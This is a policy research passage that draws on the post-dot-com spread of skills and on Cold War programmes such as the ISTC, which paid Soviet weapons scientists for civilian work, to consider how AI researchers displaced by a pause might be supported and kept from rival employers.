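Workers who left technology firms took with them skills that other companies needed. Tambe examined whether e-commerce skills, such as building websites and the databases behind them, spread to other American industries in this way and raised productivity there.

Tambe got the career histories of hundreds of thousands of IT workers from a large job-search website. For each company outside the technology industry, he measured how many of its new IT staff came from technology firms, giving more weight to those where IT workers made up a large share of employees. He then estimated a production function, which relates a company's output to its capital and labour, to test whether companies that hired more workers with this experience produced more after the crash.

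Growing companies hire more people anyway, so the hiring could be a result of growth rather than its cause. To address this, Tambe compared companies that hired near technology firms with otherwise similar companies that hired elsewhere. Technology firms and their layoffs were concentrated in places such as San Jose, Seattle and San Francisco. According to press reports he cites, employers in Seattle had a flood of applications while those in Philadelphia still couldn't find enough IT staff.

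Among non-technology companies near technology firms, the share of new e-commerce workers who came from the technology industry rose from about 20% before the crash to 80% after it. The share changed little for workers with other IT skills. At companies farther away, the number of IT workers hired from technology firms barely changed.

Productivity grew faster at the nearby companies than at their counterparts from 2001 to 2005. It had grown more slowly from 1995 to 1999, by a similar margin, so much of the later gain may have been catching up. These companies may have struggled to hire good IT staff while internet firms were paying so well. The effect on a single company was small: Tambe's main estimates imply that doubling the experience hired from technology firms was associated with about 0.6% to 0.8% more output than the same doubling before the crash.

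Tambe also searched companies' annual reports for mentions of particular technologies. After the crash, companies that hired from technology firms became more likely to use e-commerce, but no more likely to adopt data mining or the large software packages for managing accounts and stock. This supports the idea that e-commerce skills, rather than IT skills in general, made the difference.

The evidence that skills moved is better than the evidence on how much they raised productivity. When Tambe compared changes within companies, he could distinguish the productivity effect from chance over four years, but not over one, two or three. The geographic variables he used to separate cause from effect explained only about 5% of the variation in hiring, and he acknowledges that this inflated the estimate. Workers reported their skills in 2006, so some may not yet have had them when they changed jobs.

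These gains can be consistent with the rapid loss of skills in France, because a skill that is very useful to a company catching up can still lose its value as the technology changes. Tambe measured productivity up to 2005, when many banks and retailers were still learning to sell online and needed people who had done it before. The French workers' pay fell behind gradually over the following decade. Tambe also measured employers' gains, not the pay of the people they hired.

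### What carries over to AI researchers

The spread of skills to nearby companies probably carries over best to AI. Frontier AI companies are also clustered in a few places, and many businesses want people who can put AI models to use. But almost any bank or retailer could adopt e-commerce, while very few employers need someone who can keep a training run going on thousands of chips. An AI researcher who moved to an ordinary company might have no use for their most specialised skills.

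Those skills might also go out of date. In an interview for HEC Stories' *Tech, a Profession Without a Future?*, Hombert said that fundamental knowledge loses value more slowly than specialised knowledge, and that it is better to understand the theory behind machine-learning algorithms than to be an expert in one piece of software. By this reasoning, a scientist who understands why training methods work would stay employable longer than an engineer who knows one company's software. The advice is plausible, though his study compared technical jobs with management jobs rather than theory with tools.

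Obsolescence could in principle limit the spread of dangerous expertise too, since a rival would gain less from someone whose knowledge was several years old. The French results are only modestly reassuring, because the ICT starters took years to fall behind and even then earned only 6% less, which suggests that most of their knowledge was still worth paying for. Moreover, their skills lost value because technology kept advancing. If a bust slowed AI progress, displaced researchers' knowledge would stay current for longer.

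The biggest difference is that most displaced dot-com workers were ordinary programmers, technicians and other staff whose skills many people shared. Their average outcomes give a rough idea of what might happen to the broader technical workforce of AI companies, but not to the few hundred people whose knowledge is hardest to replace. The French results for the tenth of skilled newcomers with the fastest wage growth don't fill this gap, because that group is still much broader. The French and Canadian records also don't cover people after they emigrate, so they can't show whether foreign employers recruited any of the best workers.

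## How did the West try to keep Soviet weapons scientists from selling their skills?

When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, it left behind thousands of people who knew how to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles to deliver them. Their employers could no longer pay them properly, and Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea. The governments responded with redirection programmes, which pay people with dangerous expertise to do civilian work. The largest was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It is the closest precedent for a scheme to support AI researchers displaced by a pause, though its founders were more worried about who might hire the scientists than about the scientists' careers.

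### A weapons complex without money

*Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002) reports that the military received about 75% of the Soviet Union's resources for science. Several hundred institutes worked on weapons of mass destruction. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a GAO audit for the US Senate, cites estimates that these institutes employed between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists, plus thousands of junior scientists and technicians. The true number was unknown, as is the number of frontier AI researchers today.

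Almost all the money for Soviet science had come from the state, and the new Russian government had more urgent problems. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) reports that by the mid-1990s many institutes received only 25% to 50% of their 1980 budgets. Arzamas-16, a closed nuclear weapons centre, reported that its state funding was about a quarter of its pre-1991 level. At the Ioffe Institute, a physics institute in St Petersburg, salaries rose from 25% of spending in 1991 to 65% in 1995, while research and equipment fell from at least 40% to 7% or less. Even so, a mid-level researcher typically earned around $100 a month in the mid-1990s, and salaries often went unpaid for months.

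American weapons scientists were among the first to raise the alarm. They had met their Soviet counterparts while working to verify nuclear test treaties, and they began visiting them almost as soon as the Soviet Union dissolved. Alessi and Lehman (1998) recall in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* that these visits helped Washington judge how desperate the scientists were, but could not provide much money. Both men served on the ISTC's governing board, so they know its early years well but are hardly neutral.

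### Two years of delay

Germany first proposed an international fund for Soviet weapons scientists in 1991. On February 17, 1992, US Secretary of State James Baker and Russian President Boris Yeltsin announced the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in the Kremlin, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010). The United States, Russia, Japan and the European Community signed the founding agreement that November.

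The Russian parliament then delayed ratification. Opponents argued that diplomatic immunity would give the centre's staff a licence to spy, and that the audit rules would let foreigners into highly sensitive facilities. The deadlock lasted until Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in autumn 1993. In December the four parties signed a protocol that let the centre operate without ratification, and it opened in March 1994, more than two years after the Kremlin announcement. Its staff had used the wait to prepare proposals, and the board approved projects for thousands of scientists at its first meeting.

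### How a weapons scientist got a grant

Under the ISTC's *Statute* (1994), any person, institution or government could propose a project. In practice, weapons scientists applied as a team through their institute. They described the research, listed the participants and estimated the costs.

The government of the country where the team worked had to approve the proposal before the ISTC's board could consider it. That government also certified that the senior scientists had weapons expertise, which the US State Department could not check independently. Scientific advisers appointed by the member governments had 30 days to review the proposal, and the board normally had at least 45 days to consider it.

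Each donor chose which projects to fund rather than paying into a common pool. American officials first checked whether a project conflicted with US policy, for example because the institute was working with Iranian scientists in a sensitive field. Outside scientists judged the quality of the research. The reviewers normally recommended rejecting a project if fewer than half of its scientists had been senior weapons scientists, unless another donor was sharing the cost. Finally, officials looked for military uses. They turned down a proposal for a rocket designed to launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads.

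Many good proposals failed for lack of money. Before a board meeting in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals to the Moscow centre and found that 92 met its criteria, but funded only 31.

A successful team signed an agreement that set out its tasks, budget and reporting duties. In 1998 the average project cost about $320,000 and lasted 30 months. Participants recorded their working days on timesheets, and their institutes sent financial reports every quarter. After checking the reports, the ISTC paid the scientists tax-free, directly into their personal bank accounts. Each institute could claim at most 10% for overheads such as heating and electricity. Directors therefore couldn't take the grants, although they could reduce a recipient's ordinary pay to even out salaries among their staff.

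In 2001 a senior scientist received $20 to $22 a day, about five times the average Russian wage. Participants could work up to 220 days a year, so a full-time participant could earn roughly $4,400 to $4,800. But of the 6,544 senior scientists on projects funded by the State Department in 2000, at the Moscow centre and its Ukrainian counterpart, only 207 worked 200 days or more. Three-quarters worked 100 days or fewer, which would have earned them no more than about $2,200. Most participants kept their jobs at weapons institutes and used the programme to supplement their salaries.

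### What the auditors could see

ISTC specialists and accountants visited each institute for a day at least once during a project. They interviewed scientists in private, compared timesheets with the financial reports and looked at experimental results or prototypes. Most of these inspectors were Russian, and many were former weapons scientists. The US Defense Department's contract auditors also did 84 audits of the two centres' projects in 1999 and 2000, and brought technical experts to 44 of them.

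They mostly found minor problems. The most serious violation officials at the Ukrainian centre could recall was by a scientist who charged for time he spent in hospital, and he paid the money back. At one Russian institute, however, some scientists could not show they had done the work they charged for. The State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute resolved the problem.

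Each project agreement listed the parts of the site, equipment, records and staff that auditors could see, and the institute could close off the rest. The ISTC normally had to give at least 20 days' notice of a visit, and in practice it gave 20 to 35. American officials told GAO that this notice gave scientists a chance to cover up problems.

Auditors also couldn't check what a scientist did on days when the ISTC wasn't paying. The agreements even let participants continue research on Russia's own nuclear weapons. This was tolerable because the programme aimed mainly to keep expertise from reaching other countries. The same arrangement would work less well under an AI pause, because a researcher could spend 100 days a year on approved projects and the rest on research that the pause prohibited.

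### What it cost and how many it reached

By April 2012 the ISTC had spent more than $860 million on about 2,760 projects with about 74,000 participants, according to its own figures in the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013). WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* (2011) gives 76,000 scientists, and The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011) puts the cost at $1 billion. The $1 billion may include administration or money promised to unfinished projects.

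The ISTC's figures work out to about $11,600 per participant over 18 years, including equipment, travel and overheads. Supporting AI researchers at anything near their current pay would cost far more. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's personnel spending was almost four times the ISTC's 18-year total.

The 74,000 participants include technicians and scientists who had never worked on weapons. By early 2001, the Moscow and Ukrainian centres together had employed about 21,000 senior weapons scientists. This was between 28% and 70% of all such scientists, depending on which estimate of their number is right. The State Department guessed about half, based on anecdotal evidence.

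Up to March 2001, the United States had provided 45% of the project money for the ISTC in Moscow, the European Union 35% and Japan 13%. The centre also tried to attract private money. From 1997, companies such as 3M and Dow Chemical could commission research through it without paying Russian taxes, and Alessi and Lehman hoped that this would eventually end its dependence on government subsidies.

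### Jobs, grants and emergency cash

Several other schemes supported scientists in the former Soviet Union. The spending figures below come from GAO, except for the International Science Foundation's, which comes from Dezhina and Graham:

| Scheme | Began work | What it offered | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology Center in Ukraine | 1995 | Research grants like the ISTC's | $45 million on projects by March 2001 |
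| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention | 1994 | Research with American companies, meant to lead to permanent jobs | About $110 million committed by December 2000 |
| Nuclear Cities Initiative | 1998 | Civilian jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities | About $16 million committed by December 2000 |
| International Science Foundation | 1992 | Grants for basic research | About $130 million from 1993 to 1996 |

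Ukraine was reluctant to join a centre based in Moscow, so it founded its own with the United States, Canada and Sweden. The two centres had almost the same procedures, but the Ukrainian one was much smaller and depended on the United States for 72% of its project money.

The US Energy Department ran the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention to create jobs that would outlast the subsidies. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) explains that every project needed a basic business plan and an American company willing to share the costs. The department's own laboratories, such as Los Alamos, supervised the work and at first received much of the budget. A 1999 GAO report found that 63% of the programme's money had stayed in the United States, according to Internet Scout's summary, *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. The department later required at least 65% of each project's funding to go abroad.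 Congress also barred the programme from paying anyone still developing chemical or biological weapons, or missiles to deliver them, a restriction the ISTC did not have.

The Nuclear Cities Initiative aimed to bring civilian employers to cities such as Arzamas-16, rather than pay scientists directly, and to help Russia shrink its nuclear weapons complex. It ended in September 2006, after the agreement between the US and Russian governments expired.

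Private donors could act faster. In the early 1990s there was no proper way to send money to Soviet or Russian scientists through a bank, so foreign colleagues carried cash into the country and handed it out at conferences. The financier George Soros set up the International Science Foundation in 1992, and it soon made more than 25,000 emergency grants of $500, about $12.5 million in total. Each grant was worth about five months' salary for a mid-level researcher at mid-1990s pay rates. The grants went out while the ISTC was still waiting for Russian approval. The foundation could move quickly partly because it supported basic scientists in general and did not have to identify those with weapons expertise. This also meant that it could not concentrate its money on the most dangerous people.

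### The hidden biologists

Biological weapons scientists were harder to find than nuclear ones. The 1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention had banned their work, so the Soviet government hid most of it in institutes that appeared to be civilian. *Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article by Jonathan Tucker in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes 47 such facilities. Some belonged to the Academy of Sciences or to the agriculture and health ministries, and others to Biopreparat, which presented itself as a pharmaceutical organisation. The West learned the full extent of the programme only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. One of them, Kenneth Alibek, estimated that about 70,000 people had worked in it, including those at five military institutes.

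Yeltsin admitted in April 1992 that the biological weapons programme existed and ordered its closure, which put many of its staff out of work. The research centre at Obolensk, near Moscow, lost 54% of its staff between 1990 and 1996, and 28% of its scientists with doctorates. Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told Congress in 1992 that he was particularly worried about "bioweaponeers" whose skills had no civilian counterpart.

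The ISTC concentrated at first on nuclear and missile experts and was slow to reach former biological weapons specialists. By 1996, only 4% of its projects involved them. Tucker gives a share of about 15% for 1998. This is probably a share of projects rather than people, because he counts 1,055 biologists among 17,800 recipients, or about 6%.

One reason for the delay was that research on dangerous germs can serve either defence or attack, depending largely on the researchers' intentions. A grant to study plague might produce a vaccine, but some members of Congress feared it might also keep a weapons team together. Supporters of the projects replied that Russia would study these germs anyway, and that cooperation at least let American scientists into formerly top-secret laboratories. Officials would face a similar difficulty with AI, since the same training methods can make a model better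 at both medicine and cyberattacks.

By 2001, four institutes under the Russian defence ministry had still not submitted a single proposal to the ISTC. Because every project needed the government's consent, Russia could keep foreigners out of its most secretive laboratories by not applying.

The grants also paid only about $400 to $700 a month in the late 1990s, while Iran reportedly offered some biologists as much as $5,000. American officials were counting on most scientists preferring to stay at home. Funding for biology eventually grew, and by 2012 the life sciences had received $234 million, about 27% of the ISTC's project money.

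### Why Russia left

On August 11, 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree withdrawing Russia from the ISTC, and gave no reason. The founding agreement required only six months' notice, but hundreds of Russian projects were still running. In the ISTC's *Statement of the 52nd Governing Board* (2010), the donors noted that Russia would have to stay until at least the end of 2014 for those projects to finish normally. In 2011, Russia agreed to let them finish.

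Russian officials thought the job was finished. Sergei Kislyak, who had negotiated the centre's creation and was then ambassador to Washington, told a reporter in 2011 that "the mission has been accomplished." Russia had almost $500 billion in currency reserves by then, its science budgets had partly recovered, and most of the Soviet-era weapons scientists had retired or died. The government increasingly saw foreign aid as an embarrassment.

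The old fear of espionage also remained. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general at Harvard University, said that the Russian security service and the FBI had long worried about scientists accidentally revealing secrets during joint projects, and that Russia took the risk more seriously. Commercial secrets were also a concern, because Russia's atomic energy ministry, which had provided the ISTC's first offices, had become Rosatom, a state corporation that competed with companies from the donor countries to build nuclear power stations.

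Many Russian scientists wanted to keep the centre but had little say, which WMD Junction attributes to a long decline in their political influence. In 1986 half the members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, had trained and worked as scientists or engineers. By 2011 veterans of the security services held many of the most powerful positions.

The donors may have been partly to blame. According to the Wilson Center, Glenn Schweitzer, the ISTC's first director, argues that the donors kept treating Russia as an aid recipient long after its circumstances had changed. Alessi and Lehman had written in 1998 that the centre succeeded because its members treated Russia as an equal. The two accounts are compatible, since an arrangement that seemed equal when Russia was nearly bankrupt could easily have seemed condescending ten years later.

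The Moscow office closed in July 2015, and the headquarters moved to Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan, which had offered to host it. A new agreement that December established the centre there permanently. It has since worked far outside the former Soviet Union, for example on nuclear safety in Africa and on a 2019 exercise in Lebanon to prepare for chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*.

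The Ukrainian centre also took on new work, and in September 2025 it was training doctors and rescue workers in Azerbaijan to deal with similar emergencies. On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the centre and 65 other international organisations, as Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026) reports.

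## Did the programmes for weapons scientists work?

A redirection programme succeeds when it keeps a weapons scientist from going to work for Iran or North Korea. Nobody can observe this directly, because the move never happens. The ISTC could count its projects and participants, but it counted scientists who never meant to leave the same as those who were about to go.

Schweitzer wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) that few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets. As the ISTC's first director, he had an interest in saying so, but later accounts have added only a handful of cases. There may be few known cases because the grants worked, because the scientists didn't want to go, because foreign governments made few offers, or because nobody noticed the departures.

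### What scientists said they would do

The best attempt to measure the effect of the grants is a survey by Deborah Ball, an analyst at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin. Their paper *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) reports that one in five of the scientists surveyed would consider working in a "rogue" state, Washington's term for hostile governments seeking weapons of mass destruction. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, their summary of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004, gives the figure as 21% and names the countries as Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea.

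The sample was more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied and failed, and 38% had never applied. Of those with a grant, 12% were willing to work in one of the four countries, compared with 25% of those without one. Ball concluded that "the programs work."

With about 300 people in each group, chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. But the grants were not awarded at random. Scientists who win grants may be better at their jobs, and so have better prospects in Russia or the West even without the money. Ball partly answered this by showing that scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those who had won only Russian ones, so the ability to win grants doesn't explain the whole difference. The unsuccessful applicants would make a better comparison, since they had also wanted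 Western money, but there were only about 70 of them, and the 25% figure combines them with people who never applied.

The published percentages are also slightly inconsistent. If half the sample was at 12% and the other half at 25%, the average would be 18.5%, not 21%. Missing answers or a slightly different question might explain the difference. The direction of the result is probably right, but its size is approximate.

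The meaning of the 21% figure also depends on what the scientists thought they were agreeing to. The lecture summary describes them as "likely to consider relocating" to a country where they could work in their field, while according to the journal abstract they said they would consider working there. Scientists who would consider a job may not take it, and a job in physics or biology need not involve weapons. On the other hand, some people may have hidden their interest from an interviewer.

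The survey also excluded the scientists who worried Western governments most, the nuclear weapons designers at places such as Arzamas-16, because Russia's atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes. Among the scientists who did take part, those with weapons experience were no more or less willing to go than the rest. The US State Department paid for the study through its ISTC programme to evaluate that programme, which is another reason to want an independent check.

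*Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov 2001) covers some of the missing people. Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist who specialised in migration, surveyed staff in five nuclear cities, including Sarov (formerly Arzamas-16), and at three missile enterprises.

| Answer | Nuclear cities | Missile enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Had to take a second job | 58% | 28% |
| Conditions had worsened since 1992 | 89% | 67% |
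| Would like to work abroad or emigrate | 14% | 25% |
| Would work in another country's military complex | No figure | 21% |

More than 62% of employees in the nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month. A senior scientist on an ISTC project could earn more than that in three days, so the grants were a strong incentive for anyone who could get one.

The 21% of missile specialists who would work for a foreign military does not confirm Ball and Gerber's 21%, because "another country" could mean France or the United States. In the nuclear cities, 6% were interested in moving "any place at all", which may be closer to the share who would have accepted an offer from North Korea. One respondent saw nothing wrong with taking the money: "after all, I will be working, not robbing or killing."

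Hardship alone doesn't explain who wanted to leave. Nuclear staff were more likely to report worsening conditions and to have second jobs, yet they were less interested in going abroad. They may have felt more loyalty or had less hope of getting permission. People in closed cities might also have been more careful about what they told a sociologist.

### What official reviewers found

A National Research Council committee visited 13 institutes, met about 100 scientists, and concluded in its 1996 review that the ISTC had achieved its main objective of giving weapons scientists civilian work. By March 1996 about 12,500 people had received at least some salary from the centre. On average the grants paid for half a researcher's time. At Arzamas-16, about 50 projects supported 1,200 scientists, out of a staff of around 20,000.

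That objective was an activity, and the committee had less evidence about the outcome. It believed that grant holders had become less likely to emigrate, except perhaps to Europe or the United States. This is plausible, but the committee relied on visits and conversations with people who hoped the grants would continue. Reaching thousands of scientists was also not enough. The National Research Council warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed American atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could cause damage, and that the ISTC could not prevent determined espionage by itself.

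Employment in research institutes across the former Soviet Union fell by 40% between 1989 and 1993, but the National Research Council committee's chapter on emigration cites Russian figures of only slightly over 2,000 emigrants a year from the science sector. Of 35,000 people who emigrated from all sectors in the second half of 1992, 67 had a candidate degree, roughly equivalent to a Western PhD, and seven had the higher Russian doctorate. Institute directors said that many of their best people had instead taken non-technical commercial jobs in Russia, and the committee thought these losses had harmed Russian science more than emigration had.

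These statistics probably miss many temporary moves. The Ioffe Institute had about 100 of its 1,200 scientists working abroad at any one time, and nobody knew how many would return. Russia's statisticians described the data on emigrating scientists as very limited. Still, an undercount would have to be enormous to change the finding that most people who left science stayed in Russia.

GAO was much more critical of the US Energy Department's programmes. In 2001 it reported that 70% of the $15.9 million spent on the Nuclear Cities Initiative had stayed in the United States, mostly at the department's own laboratories. The department called these start-up costs. The initiative's 26 projects employed about 370 people, many of them part-time, while Russian officials wanted 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs in the nuclear cities. About half the projects paid for things like medical equipment and school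 exchanges, and weren't meant to create jobs for weapons scientists. Department officials hoped these projects would make the cities more attractive to investors, but none of the industry officials GAO spoke to said they would.

The Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention had more to show on paper. By April 2007 the Energy Department reported that the programme had supplemented the pay of 16,770 people and created 2,790 long-term private jobs. GAO checked the first claim against payment records from 97 projects, and the second by interviewing companies and institutes:

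| What GAO examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Paid participants who claimed no weapons experience | 3,472 of 6,453 (54%) |
| Money paid to those participants | $10.1 million of $25.1 million (40%) |
| Participants born in 1970 or later | 972 of 6,453 (15%) |
| Projects with too few Soviet-era weapons specialists under the programme's rules | 58 of 97 (60%) |
| Reported jobs that were part-time | 898 of 2,790 (32%) |

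GAO chose the 97 projects for variety and could use only those with complete records, so they were not a random sample. The 54% also depends on what participants wrote about themselves. Government auditors found that 90% of the people on one project lacked weapons experience, and officials at the American laboratory in charge replied that the Russians had been told not to discuss it. GAO was unconvinced, because the project's leader and others had been able to declare their backgrounds when they applied for payment. Weapons experience could also be overstated. An American official was confident that his project supported former biological weapons scientists until its Russian leader told GAO that neither he nor his institute had ever done such work.

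Some of the reported jobs were hard to find. One institute had reported 350, but its officials could account for no more than 160 there, mostly part-time. A project on thorium fuel for nuclear reactors was supposed to have created 510 jobs, but more than 400 of them had depended on a separate Energy Department contract. No more than 12 people were still doing related work when GAO asked.

By 2007 the original danger had also faded. Officials at 14 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes GAO visited said they were paying salaries regularly and saw little danger of their scientists going to hostile countries. Many were more worried about losing people to the United States and Western Europe, and were using American money to keep them. These officials had a financial reason to exaggerate the danger, so their reassurance deserves some weight.

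The Energy Department agreed that the threat of mass migration had subsided but still feared "targeted recruitment" of particular people. It rejected GAO's call to reassess the programme and pointed to its own reviews in 2004 and 2006. GAO answered that neither had examined the programme separately. The State Department had begun to end support for institutes that no longer needed it, but the Energy Department was still paying for 35 projects at 17 of them.

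Many of the same institute officials said the money had been particularly helpful in the late 1990s, when their institutes were in financial trouble, so the 2007 report shouldn't be read as a judgement on how the programmes did in that decade. GAO had also been less critical of the State Department's science centres, which its 2001 audit found were following their monitoring procedures. The evidence is strongest against the attempt to create permanent jobs, which was harder than paying scientists for research because it required customers and investors that Russia often didn't have.

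### Scientists who went, or tried to

The best-known attempt to recruit a whole group began in early 1992 in Miass, a missile-building city in the Urals. A man who claimed to have Moscow's authority asked local officials whether their employees would like to work in China or North Korea. Ten people left for North Korea in August, and in October the Russian authorities stopped another group at a Moscow airport. They also expelled two North Korean diplomats. This account comes from *Russia blocks scientists' departure*, a Reuter story in The Independent that relied on a Russian security official.

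In their introduction to Tikhonov's report, Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal also date the airport incident to 1992 and call it the only known attempt by a large group to leave. They add that representatives of the group had apparently visited North Korea beforehand to see the working and living conditions. But IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles* dates the arrests to the summer of 1993 and puts the number at more than 60, including family members. The two accounts could describe separate incidents, but they are similar enough that one of the dates is probably wrong.

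It is well established that North Korea recruited missile specialists from Miass and that Russia stopped some of them at the airport, but it is less clear how many others got through. Pikayev and Wolfsthal knew of no concrete evidence of further departures, which is hard to reconcile with reports that ten people left in August. IOL reports that American, Russian and South Korean intelligence officials later concluded that some of the scientists reached North Korea, where they offered blueprints and technical advice.

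It is harder still to establish what North Korea gained from them. Its Hwasong-10 missile, which flew successfully in June 2016, appears to use the same engine as the Soviet R-27, a submarine missile designed by the institute in Miass. Shuster (2018), in *Did Ukrainian Scientists Arm North Korea's Nuclear Power?*, reports that North Korea could not launch warheads without Russian or Ukrainian technology. The engine's resemblance shows that Soviet designs reached North Korea, but it doesn't establish who brought them. The technology could have come as drawings or engines rather than through scientists, and the test took place more than 20 years after the airport arrests.

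The main Iranian case became public only in November 2011, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, reported that a foreign expert had worked in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. A member state had told the agency that he had spent much of his career in his home country's nuclear weapons programme. News organisations identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former employee of the Soviet weapons centre at Snezhinsk. His stated purpose in Iran was to help produce nanodiamonds, microscopic diamonds made with explosives, but he also lectured on the physics of explosions.

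The IAEA confirmed through three separate routes, including Danilenko himself, that he had been in Iran, but whether he helped with weapons is disputed. The agency said it had strong indications that his work had helped Iran develop a system for setting off high explosives, which could be used in a nuclear weapon. Danilenko told a Russian newspaper that he was not a nuclear physicist and had not founded Iran's nuclear programme. Both could be true even if his knowledge of explosives was useful to weapons designers. Nanodiamonds have civilian uses, so the project itself doesn't show whether he helped with weapons.

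Evidence on chemical and biological weapons specialists is thinner. *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon* (Shalkovskyi, 2002), a master's thesis by a Ukrainian diplomat, concludes that Iran and Syria hired some Russians but that the overall loss was very limited. It judges that American-funded programmes appeared effective, while Russia's own failed for lack of money. Shalkovskyi worked from newspapers, journals and websites, which would not mention anyone who left unnoticed.

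Some scientists may have accepted Western grants while also helping hostile countries. GAO contended in a 1999 report that some scientists in the Energy Department's programmes had continued to assist other countries' weapons programmes, according to Internet Scout's summary of the report. The summary gives no names or numbers, so it is hard to say how common the problem was.

### Why were there so few known cases?

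Far more scientists were willing to take a job in a hostile country than are known to have taken one. The ISTC estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 people formed the core of Russian research on weapons of mass destruction. If between 6% (Tikhonov's share for "any place at all") and 21% (Ball and Gerber's figure) of them were open to such a job, that would be 600 to 4,200 people. This is a rough calculation, since neither survey sampled the core group as a whole. But even the lower figure is much larger than the number of known departures, which means many willing scientists must have either stayed home for other reasons or left undetected.

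The ISTC's grants cannot be what kept weapons scientists from leaving the country at first, because the centre opened only in March 1994, after weapons institutes had been losing staff for years. Vector, a large biological weapons centre in Siberia, had lost an estimated 3,500 staff by then, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Yet only one large group is known to have tried to leave the country in those years. The hope of a grant may have persuaded some scientists to wait, and private emergency grants helped others, but something else must also have kept scientists from leaving.

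The Russian state also kept weapons scientists from leaving. Security officials stopped the Miass group at a time when their government had its own reasons for keeping missile experts out of North Korea. *Russia's Policy in the Run-Up to the First North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (Radchenko, 2015) describes how Moscow threatened in September 1991 to end military cooperation and possibly oil supplies unless North Korea accepted nuclear inspections. Russia also wanted loans from South Korea, which welcomed the hard line. State control was imperfect, since ten people did leave in August, and the Russian government might have been less vigilant about a country it wanted to please.

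Many of the people who left found other work. Schweitzer writes that tens of thousands abandoned their laboratories to become traders and handymen in Russian cities. In Dawn's *Leftover nuclear nightmares* (2001), Pikayev says that many scientists had left the closed cities but had "fortunately" gone to the West. Grants from Western governments had little to do with these moves. A physicist who could earn a living by trading goods in Moscow or teaching in Germany had less reason to consider working for North Korea.

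Patriotism probably played a part too. Ball reported that Russian scientists generally felt responsible for how others used their research and put the national interest above their own. Most approved of restricting weapons researchers' right to work abroad. These attitudes may explain why about four in five would not consider working in the four countries, but they can't explain why the remaining fifth stayed.

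There is only poor evidence that family ties kept scientists from leaving, though they are a natural explanation. Older scientists were less willing to leave, perhaps because they had more to leave behind, but age also affects ambition and the chance of being hired. The group at the airport included relatives, so a recruiter could overcome family ties by inviting the whole family.

A shortage of offers might also explain much of the gap. Pikayev and Wolfsthal write that several countries of concern had invited nuclear physicists to work there, and Iran reportedly offered some biologists salaries several times the size of an ISTC grant, but nobody knows how many offers there were. A weapons programme might want only a dozen people with particular skills, and even they might be of limited help without their old colleagues and equipment. If demand was that narrow, the total number of willing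 scientists mattered less than whether the few with those skills received enough support.

Poor detection is the hardest explanation to rule out. Danilenko's work in Iran became widely known about nine years after it ended. Scientists could also pass on information without emigrating, during a short trip or by phone, fax or computer. Intelligence services therefore quite likely missed some individuals. They are less likely to have missed an exodus, since hundreds of Russian specialists living in Iran or North Korea would have been difficult to hide from several services for decades.

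The grants probably reduced the risk. Ball and Gerber's comparison supports this, though selection may explain part of the difference, and it would be surprising if a large increase in income had no effect on desperate people. But the evidence doesn't show that the grants were the main reason so few scientists are known to have left, and the events of 1992 and 1993 suggest they weren't.

### Did the grants keep weapons institutes alive?

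Critics accused the programmes of supporting weapons work. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon nonproliferation official, told The Moscow Times that the ISTC's support for weapons institutes had probably cancelled out any good it did. The environmental group Bellona (2008) reported that Congressman John Dingell cited the 2007 audit and asked whether the Energy Department's programme had "perversely funded a younger generation" of Russian weapons scientists.

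Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes told GAO's auditors that the programme helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. A grant could do this without paying for weapons work. If a Western government covered half of a scientist's time, the institute could keep him for less money and use him on military research for the other half.

The ISTC's officials replied that they had never set out to end work on Russia's own weapons. The National Research Council found no evidence that the centre's money had supported military work. This finding addresses the accusation of misuse, but not the argument that the grants freed up other money for such work.

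A better defence is that Western governments had some interest in keeping these institutes staffed. Pikayev and Wolfsthal feared that without skilled people Russia would struggle to keep its nuclear arsenal safe and reliable. A sudden collapse of the institutes would also have left many more specialists looking for work. Officials at Livermore argued that the programmes should include even young scientists with no weapons experience, because older colleagues could pass their expertise on to them. That risk was a reasonable concern, but in raising it the officials also conceded that the institutes were training successors.

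Kevin Ryan, a retired American general, argued in 2011 that Russia's military institutes posed little threat compared with the weapons programmes of Iran and North Korea, and that the United States and Russia were "not on the verge of war." His argument is weaker now, because Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. After that, few donors would have seen support for Russia's weapons institutes as a minor side effect.

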